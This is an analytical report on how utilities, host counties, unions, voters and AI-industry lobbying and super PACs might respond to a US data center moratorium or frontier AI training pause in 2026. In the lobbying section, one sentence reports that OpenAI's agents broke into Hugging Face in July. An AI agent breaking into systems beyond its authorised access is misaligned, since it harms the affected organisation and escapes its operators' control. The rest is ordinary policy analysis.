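Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, wants to combine his data center proposals into one "mega" bill in the Congress that begins in January 2027 (Saxena, 2026, *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress*). One part, the No Harm Data Centers Act, would make certain utilities charge data centers above 50 megawatts for the power and infrastructure they need. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity markets, would have sole authority to approve those prices and could fine violators up to $10 million a day. Utilities and state commissions would have reason to resist this part because it would take decisions away from the states. Other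 parts would cover water use, farmland and secrecy agreements with local officials.

Landsman also said "there has to be a slowing down" until lawmakers have decided what data centers the country needs and how to protect residents. His bills would make data centers more expensive but wouldn't stop companies from building them. The senior Democrat on the House energy committee has called for a national moratorium on new data centers, according to PYMNTS. That member would probably become chair in a Democratic majority, so utilities may soon have to take a position on a federal moratorium.

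### How hard would utilities fight?

Utilities would probably mildly oppose a pause on frontier training. Existing data centers would keep buying electricity for inference, and if they used less, minimum payments would cover some of the shortfall. A utility might have to cancel some projects, but it would have little reason to take a public position on which AI models companies should train.

A construction moratorium lasting years would matter more to utilities, because it would stop the growth they have promised shareholders. AEP would have a strong reason to oppose one, and Duke a weaker reason if the $5 billion to $10 billion is a good guide to its exposure. They would have experienced lobbyists in every state where they operate. But their customers are already angry about electricity prices, which have risen 45% since May 2020 according to Stop Greed, Build Green's *The Black Box of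 Utility Capital Expenditure* (2026), a critique of utility profits. Campaigning for more data centers could make a utility's next price increase harder to win, so utilities might prefer to let technology companies lead the opposition.

In a full halt, utilities would mainly try to recover their costs. Some data center companies would fail and stop making their minimum payments, and utilities would ask commissions to let them charge other customers for the shortfall, as they did in the 1990s when competition threatened the value of their power plants. Commissions would then have to choose between raising household bills and letting utilities' shareholders take the loss. Utilities could accept the pause if commissions let them recover the costs, but independent generators and turbine makers would have no commission to ask for similar relief.

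## Would the places that host data centers defend them?

Places that host data centers have sunk costs too, and might resist a pause for the same reasons that companies would. A county can't return a school it built with data center taxes, and it would struggle to reverse a tax cut that those taxes paid for. How much a place has at stake depends on how far along it is. In Virginia, Loudoun County already collects more than a billion dollars a year from data centers, while Stafford County has approved five campuses and started to forecast the revenue. Many other towns have only received a developer's proposal, or fear that they will.

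### Taxes that wear out

Loudoun County has about 250 data centers and 100 more in development, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County weighs data center pause as Spanberger opposes statewide ban*. The Data Center Coalition says the data centers generated about $1.3 billion in taxes in 2026. That is roughly $3,000 for each of the county's 440,000 or so residents. Loudoun has spent the money on schools and roads and cut property taxes by about 30% over the past decade, according to Marketplace's *"Data Center Alley" in suburban Virginia may be hitting a dead end* (2026).

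Estimates of Loudoun County's dependence on data centers vary. Marketplace says they provide almost 40% of tax revenue. Loudoun Coalition, a local civic group, puts their share of local taxes at 45% in its *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026). County leaders claim that data centers generate more than half of the county's budget, according to FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County supervisors advance 12-month data center moratorium*, but that seems too high. The county adopted a $5.4 billion budget for fiscal year 2027, according to Blue Ridge Leader's *Loudoun County Adopts $5.4 Billion FY2027 Budget, Cuts Vehicle Tax Rate* (2026), and the $1.3 billion from data centers is about a quarter of that. Their share of the budget is smaller than their share of local taxes because those taxes pay for only part of the budget.

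Loudoun taxes data center equipment every year at $4.15 per $100 of its value, so the tax on each machine falls as it ages. Suppose data centers in a county buy $1 billion of servers a year, and the county values a server at 50% of its cost in the first year, then 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and nothing. At Loudoun's rate, the county would collect about $62 million a year for as long as the purchases continued.

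| Tax on servers ($ million) | Purchases continue | Purchases halve | Purchases stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 62 | 52 | 42 |
| Year 2 | 62 | 44 | 25 |
| Year 3 | 62 | 37 | 12 |
| Year 4 | 62 | 33 | 4 |
| Year 5 | 62 | 31 | 0 |

The county collects the same tax on a server whether it trains a model or answers customers' questions, so a pause on frontier training would reduce receipts only if owners bought fewer machines. An ordinary construction moratorium would let owners keep replacing servers in existing buildings, so the county would lose revenue growth but not current revenue. In a full halt, owners would probably stop buying servers and might also sell machines to buyers elsewhere.

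Loudoun has prepared for a small drop in data center revenue. Blue Ridge Leader's *Hemstreet presents proposed budget for FY 2026* describes a reserve fund that the county created in 2023, with a target of 10% of a year's data center revenue. In the example, that would be $6 million. If purchases halved, the reserve would cover about 60% of the first year's shortfall and none of the shortfall in later years.

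### Why did Loudoun vote for a pause?

On November 17, 2026, Loudoun's supervisors voted to pause new data center applications. FOX 5 DC's *Loudoun County leaders approve 10-month pause on data center applications* reports a ten-month pause, while Cornfield's (2026) *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months* reports twelve months, the length originally proposed. Some developers with existing applications may still go ahead. The county's attorney had told supervisors that an indefinite moratorium would be illegal, and the Data Center Coalition warned that developers might sue even over a temporary one.

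The pause costs Loudoun little in the short run, because the county has so many data centers running or on the way. The pause could even help the county. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) notes that existing data centers may command higher rents as new limits reduce competition, and a building that earns more rent usually has a higher taxable value.

Olson's argument about small groups also applies to the industry's local opponents. Tax money benefits everyone in the county a little, while the noise and power lines bother particular neighborhoods, whose residents come to hearings. One retired teacher told Marketplace that she would pay up to $1,500 more a year in property taxes to stop new data centers. Replacing all the revenue from existing ones would cost a family of three about $9,000 a year, which few families would willingly pay.

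Neighboring Prince William County has behaved similarly. Its data center revenue grew from about $52 million in fiscal 2020 to a projected $549.7 million in fiscal 2027, about 28% of the taxes in its general fund, according to Potomac Local's *Prince William bills to rise $203 under flat tax rate* (2026). The county has since cut its real estate tax rate. But in July its supervisors voted 8–0 against a campus of nearly 2,000 acres, according to WTOP's *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). Supporters of the campus had complained at the hearing about tax revenue the county already lost when another project collapsed.

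The two counties' decisions show that a county with a great deal of data center revenue won't necessarily fight for more. They don't show what the supervisors would do if a pause threatened the revenue they already have, because neither county's decisions would close a running data center.

### Places that are counting on the money

Stafford's finances are more sensitive to delay. Potomac Local's *Stafford Supervisors Review Data Center Revenue Forecast* (2026) describes a forecast in which gross revenue from the five approved campuses rises from $4.9 million in fiscal 2027 to $168.4 million in fiscal 2034. A delay of six to 12 months would cut the fiscal 2028 figure from $33.3 million to $3.9 million. A one-year construction moratorium that covered approved sites could therefore cost Stafford most of the data-center revenue it expects that year, though it might have little effect on Loudoun.

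Other places are already budgeting for expected growth. Fulton County, Georgia, has proposed a $1.48 billion budget for 2027 that assumes taxable property value will grow by about 7%, partly because several data centers should open that year. County staff consider the estimate high and risky (Clark 2026, *Fulton’s 2027 budget rides data center wave*). Louisa County, Virginia, has cut its personal property tax rate by 15%, and Cville Right Now's *Data center revenue helps Louisa County cut personal property tax rate* links the cut to data centers, some of which are still under construction.

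These counties have the strongest financial reason to fight a moratorium, but their leaders may not be very loyal to the industry. One Stafford supervisor called the amount of development a "bait and switch" compared with what the county had expected. Others worried that residents would gain almost nothing from buildings covered by an agreement that returns part of the tax to Amazon until 2051. A county that gives up more revenue to attract a data center has less reason to defend it.

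Counties in this position might not need to oppose a moratorium that exempted already approved projects. National Law Review says state law protects existing approvals in many places.

### Construction jobs and permanent jobs

Data centers employ far more people during construction than afterwards. Virginia's Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission found in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) that a typical 250,000-square-foot building has about 1,500 workers on site at the height of construction and about 50 once it is running, roughly half of them contractors. Construction takes 12 to 18 months, so construction workers need a steady supply of new projects.

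The commission estimated that the industry contributed 74,000 jobs a year to Virginia's economy, mostly through construction. The Data Center Coalition now claims more than 79,000, according to WTKR's *Virginia state senator calls for data center moratorium*. Both figures include jobs at other businesses, so they overstate how many people would immediately notice a data center closing.

Construction workers, like chipmakers, depend on new orders, so a moratorium would threaten their income. More than 1,000 members of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers feared for their jobs when Loudoun considered its pause. One union representative told FOX 5 DC that both parties were "playing with us."

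Some politicians who want moratoriums are trying to win the unions over. UA.News' *US voters backed restrictions on data centers in 40 votes* reports that Amy Acton, Ohio's governor-elect, supports a "conditional moratorium" under which companies would have to use only union labor and pay all their utility costs. A union might accept a short delay if its members got more of the work afterwards. Its members might also find other work in the meantime, since electricians can wire factories and power plants. Unions would be much less likely to accept a pause of several years, because most of the promised jobs would come too late for today's members.

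A pause on frontier training would worry construction unions only if companies responded by cutting data-center construction. The unions would then have reason to join a campaign against the pause, and they could point to lost jobs, which would draw more sympathy than a hyperscaler's lost profits.

### What voters did in November

On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centers, and 40 of the results favored limits, according to National Law Review. The next day, International Business Times Australia's *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress* reported that more than 30 restrictions had passed. The figures differ mostly because they come from different stages of the count. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* said early on November 4 that 33 measures had passed and six more were likely to pass.

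Other totals come from different lists. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) cites a consulting firm that counted 44 restrictions, which would fit Engadget's longer list of 45 measures if all but one passed. *Election results 2026* (Chen, 2026) reports that, by Ballotpedia's count for the whole year, 46 of 47 decided measures favored limits. The exception on every list is Harwood, North Dakota, a town of fewer than 1,000 people, where voters rejected extra review for certain industrial projects.

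Many of the measures in the other nine states cap power use, typically at 25 megawatts, or apply for a limited period such as 180 days, so Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) exaggerates in claiming that they all banned construction or halted planned facilities. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six localities that voted for outright bans. One of the toughest measures, in Kansas, imposes a ten-year ban on data centers that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day.

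Mother Jones also reports that 77% of voters in these contests rejected data center development. That share may not hold for Americans in general, because more than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives in places where opponents had already organized, and towns that wanted a data center had little reason to hold a vote.

Opposition to data centers appears widespread nationally. In an ABC News poll, 66% of respondents opposed more data centers anywhere in the country and 72% opposed them in their own communities, according to *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026), an article in the partisan outlet American Journal News. The small gap suggests that most opponents don't just want the data centers built somewhere else.

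NBC's exit poll asked how much AI and data centers had influenced people's choice of a candidate for Congress, and 56% rated the influence as major or crucial. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't show how many of these voters cared about advanced AI rather than electricity bills. It also doesn't show which way the issue moved them, though the election results suggest it mostly hurt the industry's allies.

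### Governors and Congress

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, imposed her state's one-year moratorium by executive order on July 14. Lawmakers in 15 states had proposed moratoriums by then, according to Long and Webb (2026), *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*. Bills reached the governor in only two of them, Maine and New York, and neither governor signed. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the industry's real worry was the precedent.

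More restrictions may follow in 2027. Democrats won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia after promising to restrict data centers, according to The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026). Gina Hinojosa, Texas's governor-elect, wants a moratorium, an end to the industry's tax breaks, and rules that make developers pay their full electricity costs. The governors may settle for less in office, because restrictions would also reduce investment in their states. According to Politico, as quoted in The Week, the election results were unlikely to stop construction but could make it more expensive.

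Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act on March 25, 2026. Some accounts give that date as the bill's introduction, but WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* reported that Sanders still had to introduce it formally in the Senate that week. The bill would stop the "construction or upgrading of all new AI data center projects" until Congress passed comprehensive AI legislation covering federal oversight of AI systems, job losses from automation and union labor in construction, among other subjects.

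The word "upgrading" could matter a great deal to places like Loudoun. If the ban covered only new buildings, owners of existing ones could keep replacing their servers. If regulators counted installing new servers in an existing data center as an upgrade, purchases would fall and Loudoun's tax receipts would shrink within a year.

Most lawmakers in both parties rejected the idea of a moratorium on AI data centers in March, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (2026). Support has grown since then. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, endorsed a national moratorium in June. However, Siegel and Portuondo (2026), in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill*, found that the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, kept his distance. On November 17, leading and incoming House Democrats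 also called for a national moratorium, according to the Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

Republican Senator Josh Hawley also called for a moratorium in November. According to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026), he urged Senate Republicans to act before they lost their majority. Politico described him as the highest-ranking Republican to back a national moratorium. President Trump could still veto a moratorium, and he has said communities that reject data centers are destined to become "backwards and poor."

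### Does revenue create defenders?

Virginia's governor, Abigail Spanberger, is a Democrat like Hochul, but she opposes a statewide moratorium. Virginia's data center industry is much larger than New York's, so the contrast could mean that established revenue leads officials to defend the industry. Spanberger has called a moratorium in a single county "a local choice" and noted that other counties still welcome data centers. Rowe (2026), in *Spanberger distances herself from data center ban proposals*, also reports that Virginia's new budget includes a first-of-its-kind tax on the electricity that data centers use, which gives the state a direct financial interest in keeping them running.

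The pattern inside Virginia fits this theory less well. Counties collect the taxes on data center property, yet Loudoun paused new applications while the governor opposed a statewide pause. The state's tax exemption for data center equipment cost it about $1.6 billion in fiscal 2025, according to the Loudoun County Democratic Committee, which wants to abolish the exemption (*Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*).

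Spanberger hasn't defended the industry unconditionally, either. Broadband Breakfast's *Gov. Spanberger Moves to Rein In Virginia’s Data Center Boom* (2026) describes her September plan to require local approval for any data center above 25 megawatts and make large customers pay more of the cost of the grid. She may think strict rules will satisfy voters without scaring off other businesses. The Data Center Coalition argues that moratoriums signal that an area is "closed for business", and a governor could worry about that regardless of how much her state earned from data centers.

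Fear of new data-center proposals seems to explain Virginia's politics at least as well as revenue does. Glen Sturtevant, a Republican state senator from central Virginia, wants a moratorium because developers who feel unwelcome in the north are moving toward his district, according to WVTF's *Does Virginia need a moratorium on data center construction and development?* (2026). Democrats have submitted a bill for the 2027 session that would impose a pause, and Republicans have promised one too, so Governor Spanberger may have to decide whether to veto a pause.

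### Opposing a building is not the same as opposing AI

Residents mostly object to data centers because of noise, water use, power lines, lost farmland and electricity bills. A frontier training pause would not fix these problems, since the existing buildings would keep running. Likewise, a power cap in an Ohio town would not stop a company from training a stronger model in Texas. Acton's conditions on wages and utility costs would let construction continue as long as companies paid.

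Opposition to data centers overlaps with the push to limit AI. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) argues that data centers have become a proxy for worries about AI because they are its most visible part. The Sanders bill is meant to join the two causes by making data-center construction wait for AI legislation. But a politician who won votes by opposing a local data center hasn't promised to limit AI training, and might lose interest in AI once developers agree to pay for power and build farther from houses.

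The three kinds of place would lose different things in each kind of pause.

| Place | Frontier training pause | Construction moratorium | Full halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already collecting large taxes, such as Loudoun | Some equipment tax, if owners buy fewer servers | Growth in revenue, but little of what it collects now | Most equipment tax within a few years, and permanent jobs |
| Building, such as Stafford | Projects that depend on demand for training | Most of the revenue it expects soon, unless approved sites are exempt | Nearly all the revenue it expects |
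| Facing proposals | Possibly a project that many residents don't want | The same | The same |

Host places would therefore probably split over a construction moratorium, with the towns facing proposals as its strongest supporters. Most would stay out of a dispute over frontier training, because it would affect them only indirectly. Loudoun and Stafford could unite against a full halt, and they would be able to cite its effects on schools and tax rates. Even then, the industry couldn't count on their representatives in Congress. Suhas Subramanyam, whose district includes Loudoun, went to the rally before Prince William's vote in July and urged the supervisors to "just say no."

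## What has the AI industry's political spending achieved so far?

AI companies and their investors spent heavily on American politics in 2025 and 2026, mostly to keep states from writing their own AI rules. Very little of it was openly about a pause. Much of the election money came from investors and founders, not from the companies that own data centers.

### Lobbying in Washington

Companies that lobby the federal government must report every quarter how much they spent and which subjects they raised. Meta spent the most on lobbying of any large technology company in the third quarter of 2026, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). The third-quarter figures for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), and Apple's from UA.News's *OpenAI, Anthropic and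 Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*.

| Company | July to September 2026 ($ million) | Earlier quarter ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.9 | 5.8 (third quarter of 2025) |
| Apple | 3.1 | 2.5 (third quarter of 2025) |
| Nvidia | 2.15 | 1.4 (second quarter of 2026) |
| Anthropic | 2.11 | 1.6 (first quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 1.53 | 1.0 (first quarter of 2026) |

Amazon spent $4.4 million on lobbying in the first quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Google spent $3.57 million and Microsoft $2.69 million in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

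*Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the watchdog group POGO, puts third-quarter lobbying spending by Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.5 million, nearly 60% more than a year earlier. That total is well above the $5.8 million in the table. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, because Nvidia uses the tax code's definition of lobbying and the two labs use the definition in the lobbying law.

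Lobbying has grown fastest at the AI labs, which rent most of their computing. If sunk capital drove lobbying, it should have grown fastest at the hyperscalers. Meta spent $5.8 million and Amazon $4.4 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Each spent almost exactly the same amount in its latest reported quarter, although the hyperscalers' capex rose 84% in a year. OpenAI's lobbying nearly doubled in the first half of 2026 and Anthropic's nearly tripled, according to the Financial Times. The comparison is a little unfair to the sunk-capital argument, since Meta and Amazon already had large Washington offices and the labs were starting from almost nothing.

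The sums spent on lobbying are tiny next to the assets. In the third quarter, Meta spent about 17 cents on federal lobbying for every $1,000 of capital expenditure. Its AI commitments had reached $454.5 billion, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026), and a year of lobbying at the same pace would cost about five cents per $1,000 of those commitments.

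If a pause would cost Meta $20 billion, spending about $24 million to double its lobbying for a year would be worthwhile even if it made a pause only 0.12 percentage points less likely. Meta therefore probably thinks a pause is very unlikely, or doubts that more lobbying would help. Extra lobbyists might add little because technology companies already pay for so many. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) counted $20 million of lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations in one quarter. Issue One found that six of the largest companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the next quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress.

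The totals in federal reports also leave out any money companies spend lobbying state legislatures, advertising, or funding candidates' allies.

### More organizations, with different complaints

Lobbying on data centers has spread well beyond technology companies. More than 200 organizations reported lobbying on the subject between April and June 2026, up from fewer than 100 a year earlier (Cama, 2026, *Data center boom sparks lobbying surge*). They included electric utilities, real estate developers and the unions whose members build data centers. The subjects included a national moratorium on new facilities, the closest thing to an AI pause in the lobbying record.

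These organizations aren't a coalition against a moratorium, though. One lobbyist who told Cama that almost all her clients were working on data centers represents electric cooperatives and city-owned utilities that want to protect their customers from higher bills. Companies also don't break down their lobbying costs by subject, so the $3.5 million that Pacific Gas and Electric spent that quarter could have gone mostly to other issues.

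The Data Center Coalition, a trade association, nearly tripled its lobbying between the second and third quarters of 2025, according to *Data centers have a political problem* (Miller, 2025). Bloomberg Government reports that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work that year, including a record $37.2 million in the last quarter.

### Two networks with opposite aims

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, runs a network of super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates they support. It copied the cryptocurrency industry's approach of building a large fund, attacking politicians who want stricter rules, and helping friendly ones in both parties. A rival network, Public First, launched a few months later.

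*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) lists Leading the Future's main donors. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit) gives spending and results for both networks.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, with one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stricter safeguards, with states free to pass their own laws |
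| Largest known donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, about $40 million |
| Spending | At least $54 million | Over $63 million |
| Candidates who won | 41 of 48 | 10 of 17 |

Andreessen and Horowitz founded a venture capital firm that owns a large stake in OpenAI, and Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president. Anthropic gave its money to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the Public First network, on the condition that it not be spent on elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the nonprofit had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. That left at most about $40 million for elections, so the $63 million probably includes issue advertising or money that arrived later.

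Leading the Future announced commitments of $140 million, but its known spending and the roughly $20 million it had left after the election add up to about $75 million. Its nonprofit arm may have spent more without disclosing it.

Much of the AI industry's election money in 2026 was spent countering other AI money. Public First spent more than Leading the Future. For these two networks, that contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group and is quoted by POGO as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

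### The race against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was over a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, was the lead sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, which would make AI companies publish safety plans and disclose serious incidents. Leading the Future made him its first target in November 2025, while the bill was awaiting the governor's signature (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025, *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*), but the bill still became law.

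Using federal election records, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on congressional primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores. Leading the Future spent a little over $8 million against him, and Public First spent $13 million to $15 million for him, depending on how the spending is counted. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had 39.1% to his 35% with 85% of votes counted (HR NEWS, 2026).

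Leading the Future's money may not have decided the race. A super PAC backed by former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Lasher, who also had the governor's endorsement. Lasher, too, had campaigned on AI safety, so the industry didn't gain an ally. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and many observers thought it had helped him by letting him run against the industry.

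The victory also came with a loss of future donations. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In October the investor Ron Conway, the only named Democrat among Leading the Future's donors, said he would give no more.

### Retreat before the general election

Both networks cut their spending sharply after the primaries. By October 26, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election and Public First $1.1 million, about a sixth of what they had spent on the primaries. Sledge found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

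Leading the Future still had $34 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the donors had realized how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future's own explanation, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, is that money has more effect in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. Both explanations could be true, but Brockman's and Conway's decisions suggest that the backlash mattered.

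The network's candidate lost in the competitive race where it spent the most. Two super PACs linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina, whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Trump had won the state by 18 points. Leading the Future's 41 wins out of 48 are a poor measure of its influence because many of its candidates were running in safe seats.

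The industry's losses are just as hard to interpret. Stan notes that most Republicans in the closest races lost regardless of which AI network had backed them. If candidates who wanted stricter AI rules lost alongside those who wanted looser ones, the swing toward Democrats probably explains more of the losses than AI money does.

Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on general-election ads about data centers, almost all of them negative, according to AdImpact figures cited by International Business Times Australia. That is about 17 times the roughly $10 million that Leading the Future spent on the general election. The two AI networks' ads rarely answered the criticism. The Los Angeles Times article *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes commercials from their super PACs that praised a Republican for Trump's endorsement and a Democrat for standing up to drug companies, without mentioning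 AI.

Generic ads may help a candidate win and leave that candidate grateful, but they don't persuade voters to like data centers or guarantee the candidate's loyalty. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then endorsed the kind of state regulation the group's donors oppose.

### What the money was for

The donors' main demand was preemption, a national law that would stop states from regulating AI. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes this demand as remarkably consistent across the industry's super PACs. The companies' lobbyists had a longer list of demands.

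| Aim | Who pursued it | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overriding state AI laws | Leading the Future, whose nonprofit arm announced a $10 million ad campaign | The Senate removed such a provision. Trump tried to get the same result by executive order |
| Faster construction | Technology companies, developers and unions | Executive orders in July 2025 and the permitting law, which also makes new data centers pay their own power costs |
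| Rules on chip exports | Nvidia and Anthropic lobbied on them, and Public First wants controls on advanced chips | No clear winner |
| Rules on testing and releasing models | OpenAI and Anthropic | A voluntary accord, but also a government order that halted one of Anthropic's models |
| Preventing a national construction moratorium | Some of the organizations that lobbied on data centers | No moratorium so far |

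UA.News does not list taxes among the lobbying subjects for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI. States and counties grant many of the tax breaks for data centers, so companies would probably lobby for those breaks in state capitals.

### Was any of it aimed at a pause?

News accounts of the third-quarter filings don't mention a pause on frontier training, which is unsurprising given the timing. Leading the Future began raising money a year before Amodei called for a slowdown, and it had finished with the primaries before Sanders and Casar proposed their bill in September. The filings cover only a few weeks in which a company could have lobbied against the bill.

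OpenAI also lobbied for antitrust protection when competitors share information. This could make a joint slowdown easier, because companies that agree to hold back a product together risk breaking competition law. But OpenAI may only want to exchange warnings about cyberattacks, a more routine request after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

Preemption could still matter for a pause, because a law that stopped states from regulating AI would probably also stop them from limiting training. Leading the Future's campaign against Bores was partly a warning to other legislators, and those afraid to require safety plans would be unlikely to propose a halt.

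In June 2026, the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic because of cybersecurity concerns. Axios reports that the company's models went offline while it scrambled to negotiate. This is the best test of how a lab responds when the government stops it. Anthropic's lobbying spending rose from $1.6 million in the first quarter to about $1.9 million in the second and $2.1 million in the third. The increase was modest for a company whose revenue was at risk, which suggests that a single firm facing a single agency relies more on negotiation than on a lobbying campaign. A two-year order covering the whole industry might produce a very different reaction.

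### Investors, founders and owners

Most of Leading the Future's known money came from people who own shares in AI companies, whereas the sunk-capital argument implies that data-center owners would fund political campaigns. A pause would hurt these shareholders by lowering the value of their shares, even if the companies rented all their chips. Other backers include Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, and its chief executive, Alex Karp, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog’s Online Tracker Shows Which Candidates Are Being Showered*.

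Meta is the main exception. It owns data centers, and in 2025 it set up two super PACs, one of which promised tens of millions of dollars to state candidates who favor AI. Meta might have done so anyway to protect its advertising business or to avoid differing state laws.

Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, told Scripps News that a candidate's willingness to allow data centers or deregulate AI was the main reason for the spending, which clustered in Georgia, New York and Texas. New York is on that list largely because Bores was targeted for his safety law, and Texas has many congressional seats.

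Nobody outside the Leading the Future network knows all of its donors. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny, and a watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Some of that money could have come from data center owners.

### Wins that money may not have bought

The industry has gained a lot from the Trump administration, but it is hard to say how much of that came from political spending. Leading the Future launched a month after the July 2025 orders that sped up data center construction, so its money can't have caused them. Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, told the Financial Times in July 2026 that companies had lost the fight in Congress over state laws but that little else had changed in regulation. She credited lobbying for the government's preference for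 soft signals over enforceable rules. Trump's own enthusiasm for AI could also explain that preference.

The industry's failure on state laws is weaker evidence about its ability to stop a pause than it seems. It was trying to pass legislation, which takes majorities in both houses, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and a president willing to sign, whereas stopping a pause would only require blocking one of those steps. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate". Cama thought the lobbying was keeping demands for a national moratorium "at bay".

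Once a pause became law, the advantage would shift to its supporters, who could block the new law the industry would need to end it early. Companies therefore have more reason to spend before a vote than after it, unless the pause expires automatically.

Fear of voters could weaken the industry's ability to block a pause. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told NDTV Profit that members of Congress would be "much more frightened" of voters than of pro-AI spending. This is an industry opponent's opinion, but candidates have just seen AI tested as a campaign issue in $173 million of ads.

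### After November

Companies were changing their approach before the election. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Gold (2026) reported in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that industry leaders were preparing for a Democratic Congress. Conway started a separate effort to repair relations between Silicon Valley and Democrats.

Since the election, Meta has reportedly begun building a bipartisan team, and OpenAI has planned a public relations campaign that would rename data centers "AI compute campuses". Renaming them may not achieve much. Miller described similar efforts in December 2025, when a trade group was arranging data center tours and companies were running ads about jobs, but opposition still grew during the following year.

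Democrats plan to begin with investigations. Senator Ed Markey said that technology executives would need to plant new forests for all the subpoenas (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Leading the Future says it will spend again in 2028. The lobbying reports for October to December, due in January, will be the first to cover a full quarter with a bill to pause advanced AI before Congress.

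## What happened when other industries faced stranded assets?

American electric utilities, German coal and nuclear companies, and makers of CFCs (gases once common in refrigerators and spray cans) all faced policies that threatened to make their equipment worthless early. All four policies went ahead, so these cases are a biased guide to what data center owners might do. When an industry blocks a policy, its assets keep their value and there is less to study. For example, a bill to cap American carbon emissions passed the House in 2009 but never came to a vote in the Senate. The four cases are better evidence of what owners get when they can't stop a policy than of how often they stop one.

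### American electric utilities in the 1990s

Many utilities had built nuclear plants whose power cost more than power from newer gas plants. This didn't matter while their customers had no other supplier. In the 1990s, governments began to let customers shop for cheaper power, so the utilities might not recover all they had spent on the plants. If a utility still had $2 billion to collect from customers for a plant that would earn only $1.2 billion at market prices, its stranded cost was $800 million. The research firm Resource Data International put the national total at $202 billion, including $86 billion for nuclear plants, according to the trade magazine Public Utilities Fortnightly. Some utilities also owned plants worth more than their book value, which would offset part of the loss.

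Large companies lobbied on both sides. The American Prospect's *Power Play* (2001) describes an association of industrial firms that used 6% of the nation's electricity and wanted to escape prices inflated by utilities' "nuclear mistakes". The utilities vowed to go to court against any plan that didn't repay 100% of their stranded investment. They argued that customers should take the loss because state regulators had approved the plants.

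The utilities got most of what they wanted. In Order 888, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (1996) made them open their transmission lines to competitors but let them seek recovery of "legitimate, prudent and verifiable" stranded costs. According to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Order 888, Between the Lines* (1996), this apparently gave shareholders a right to recover prudent spending. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Order 888 Petitions Strong on Stranded Costs* (1996) reported that about 90 parties asked for changes. State regulators, for instance, objected to federal control over some transmission lines and some stranded costs.

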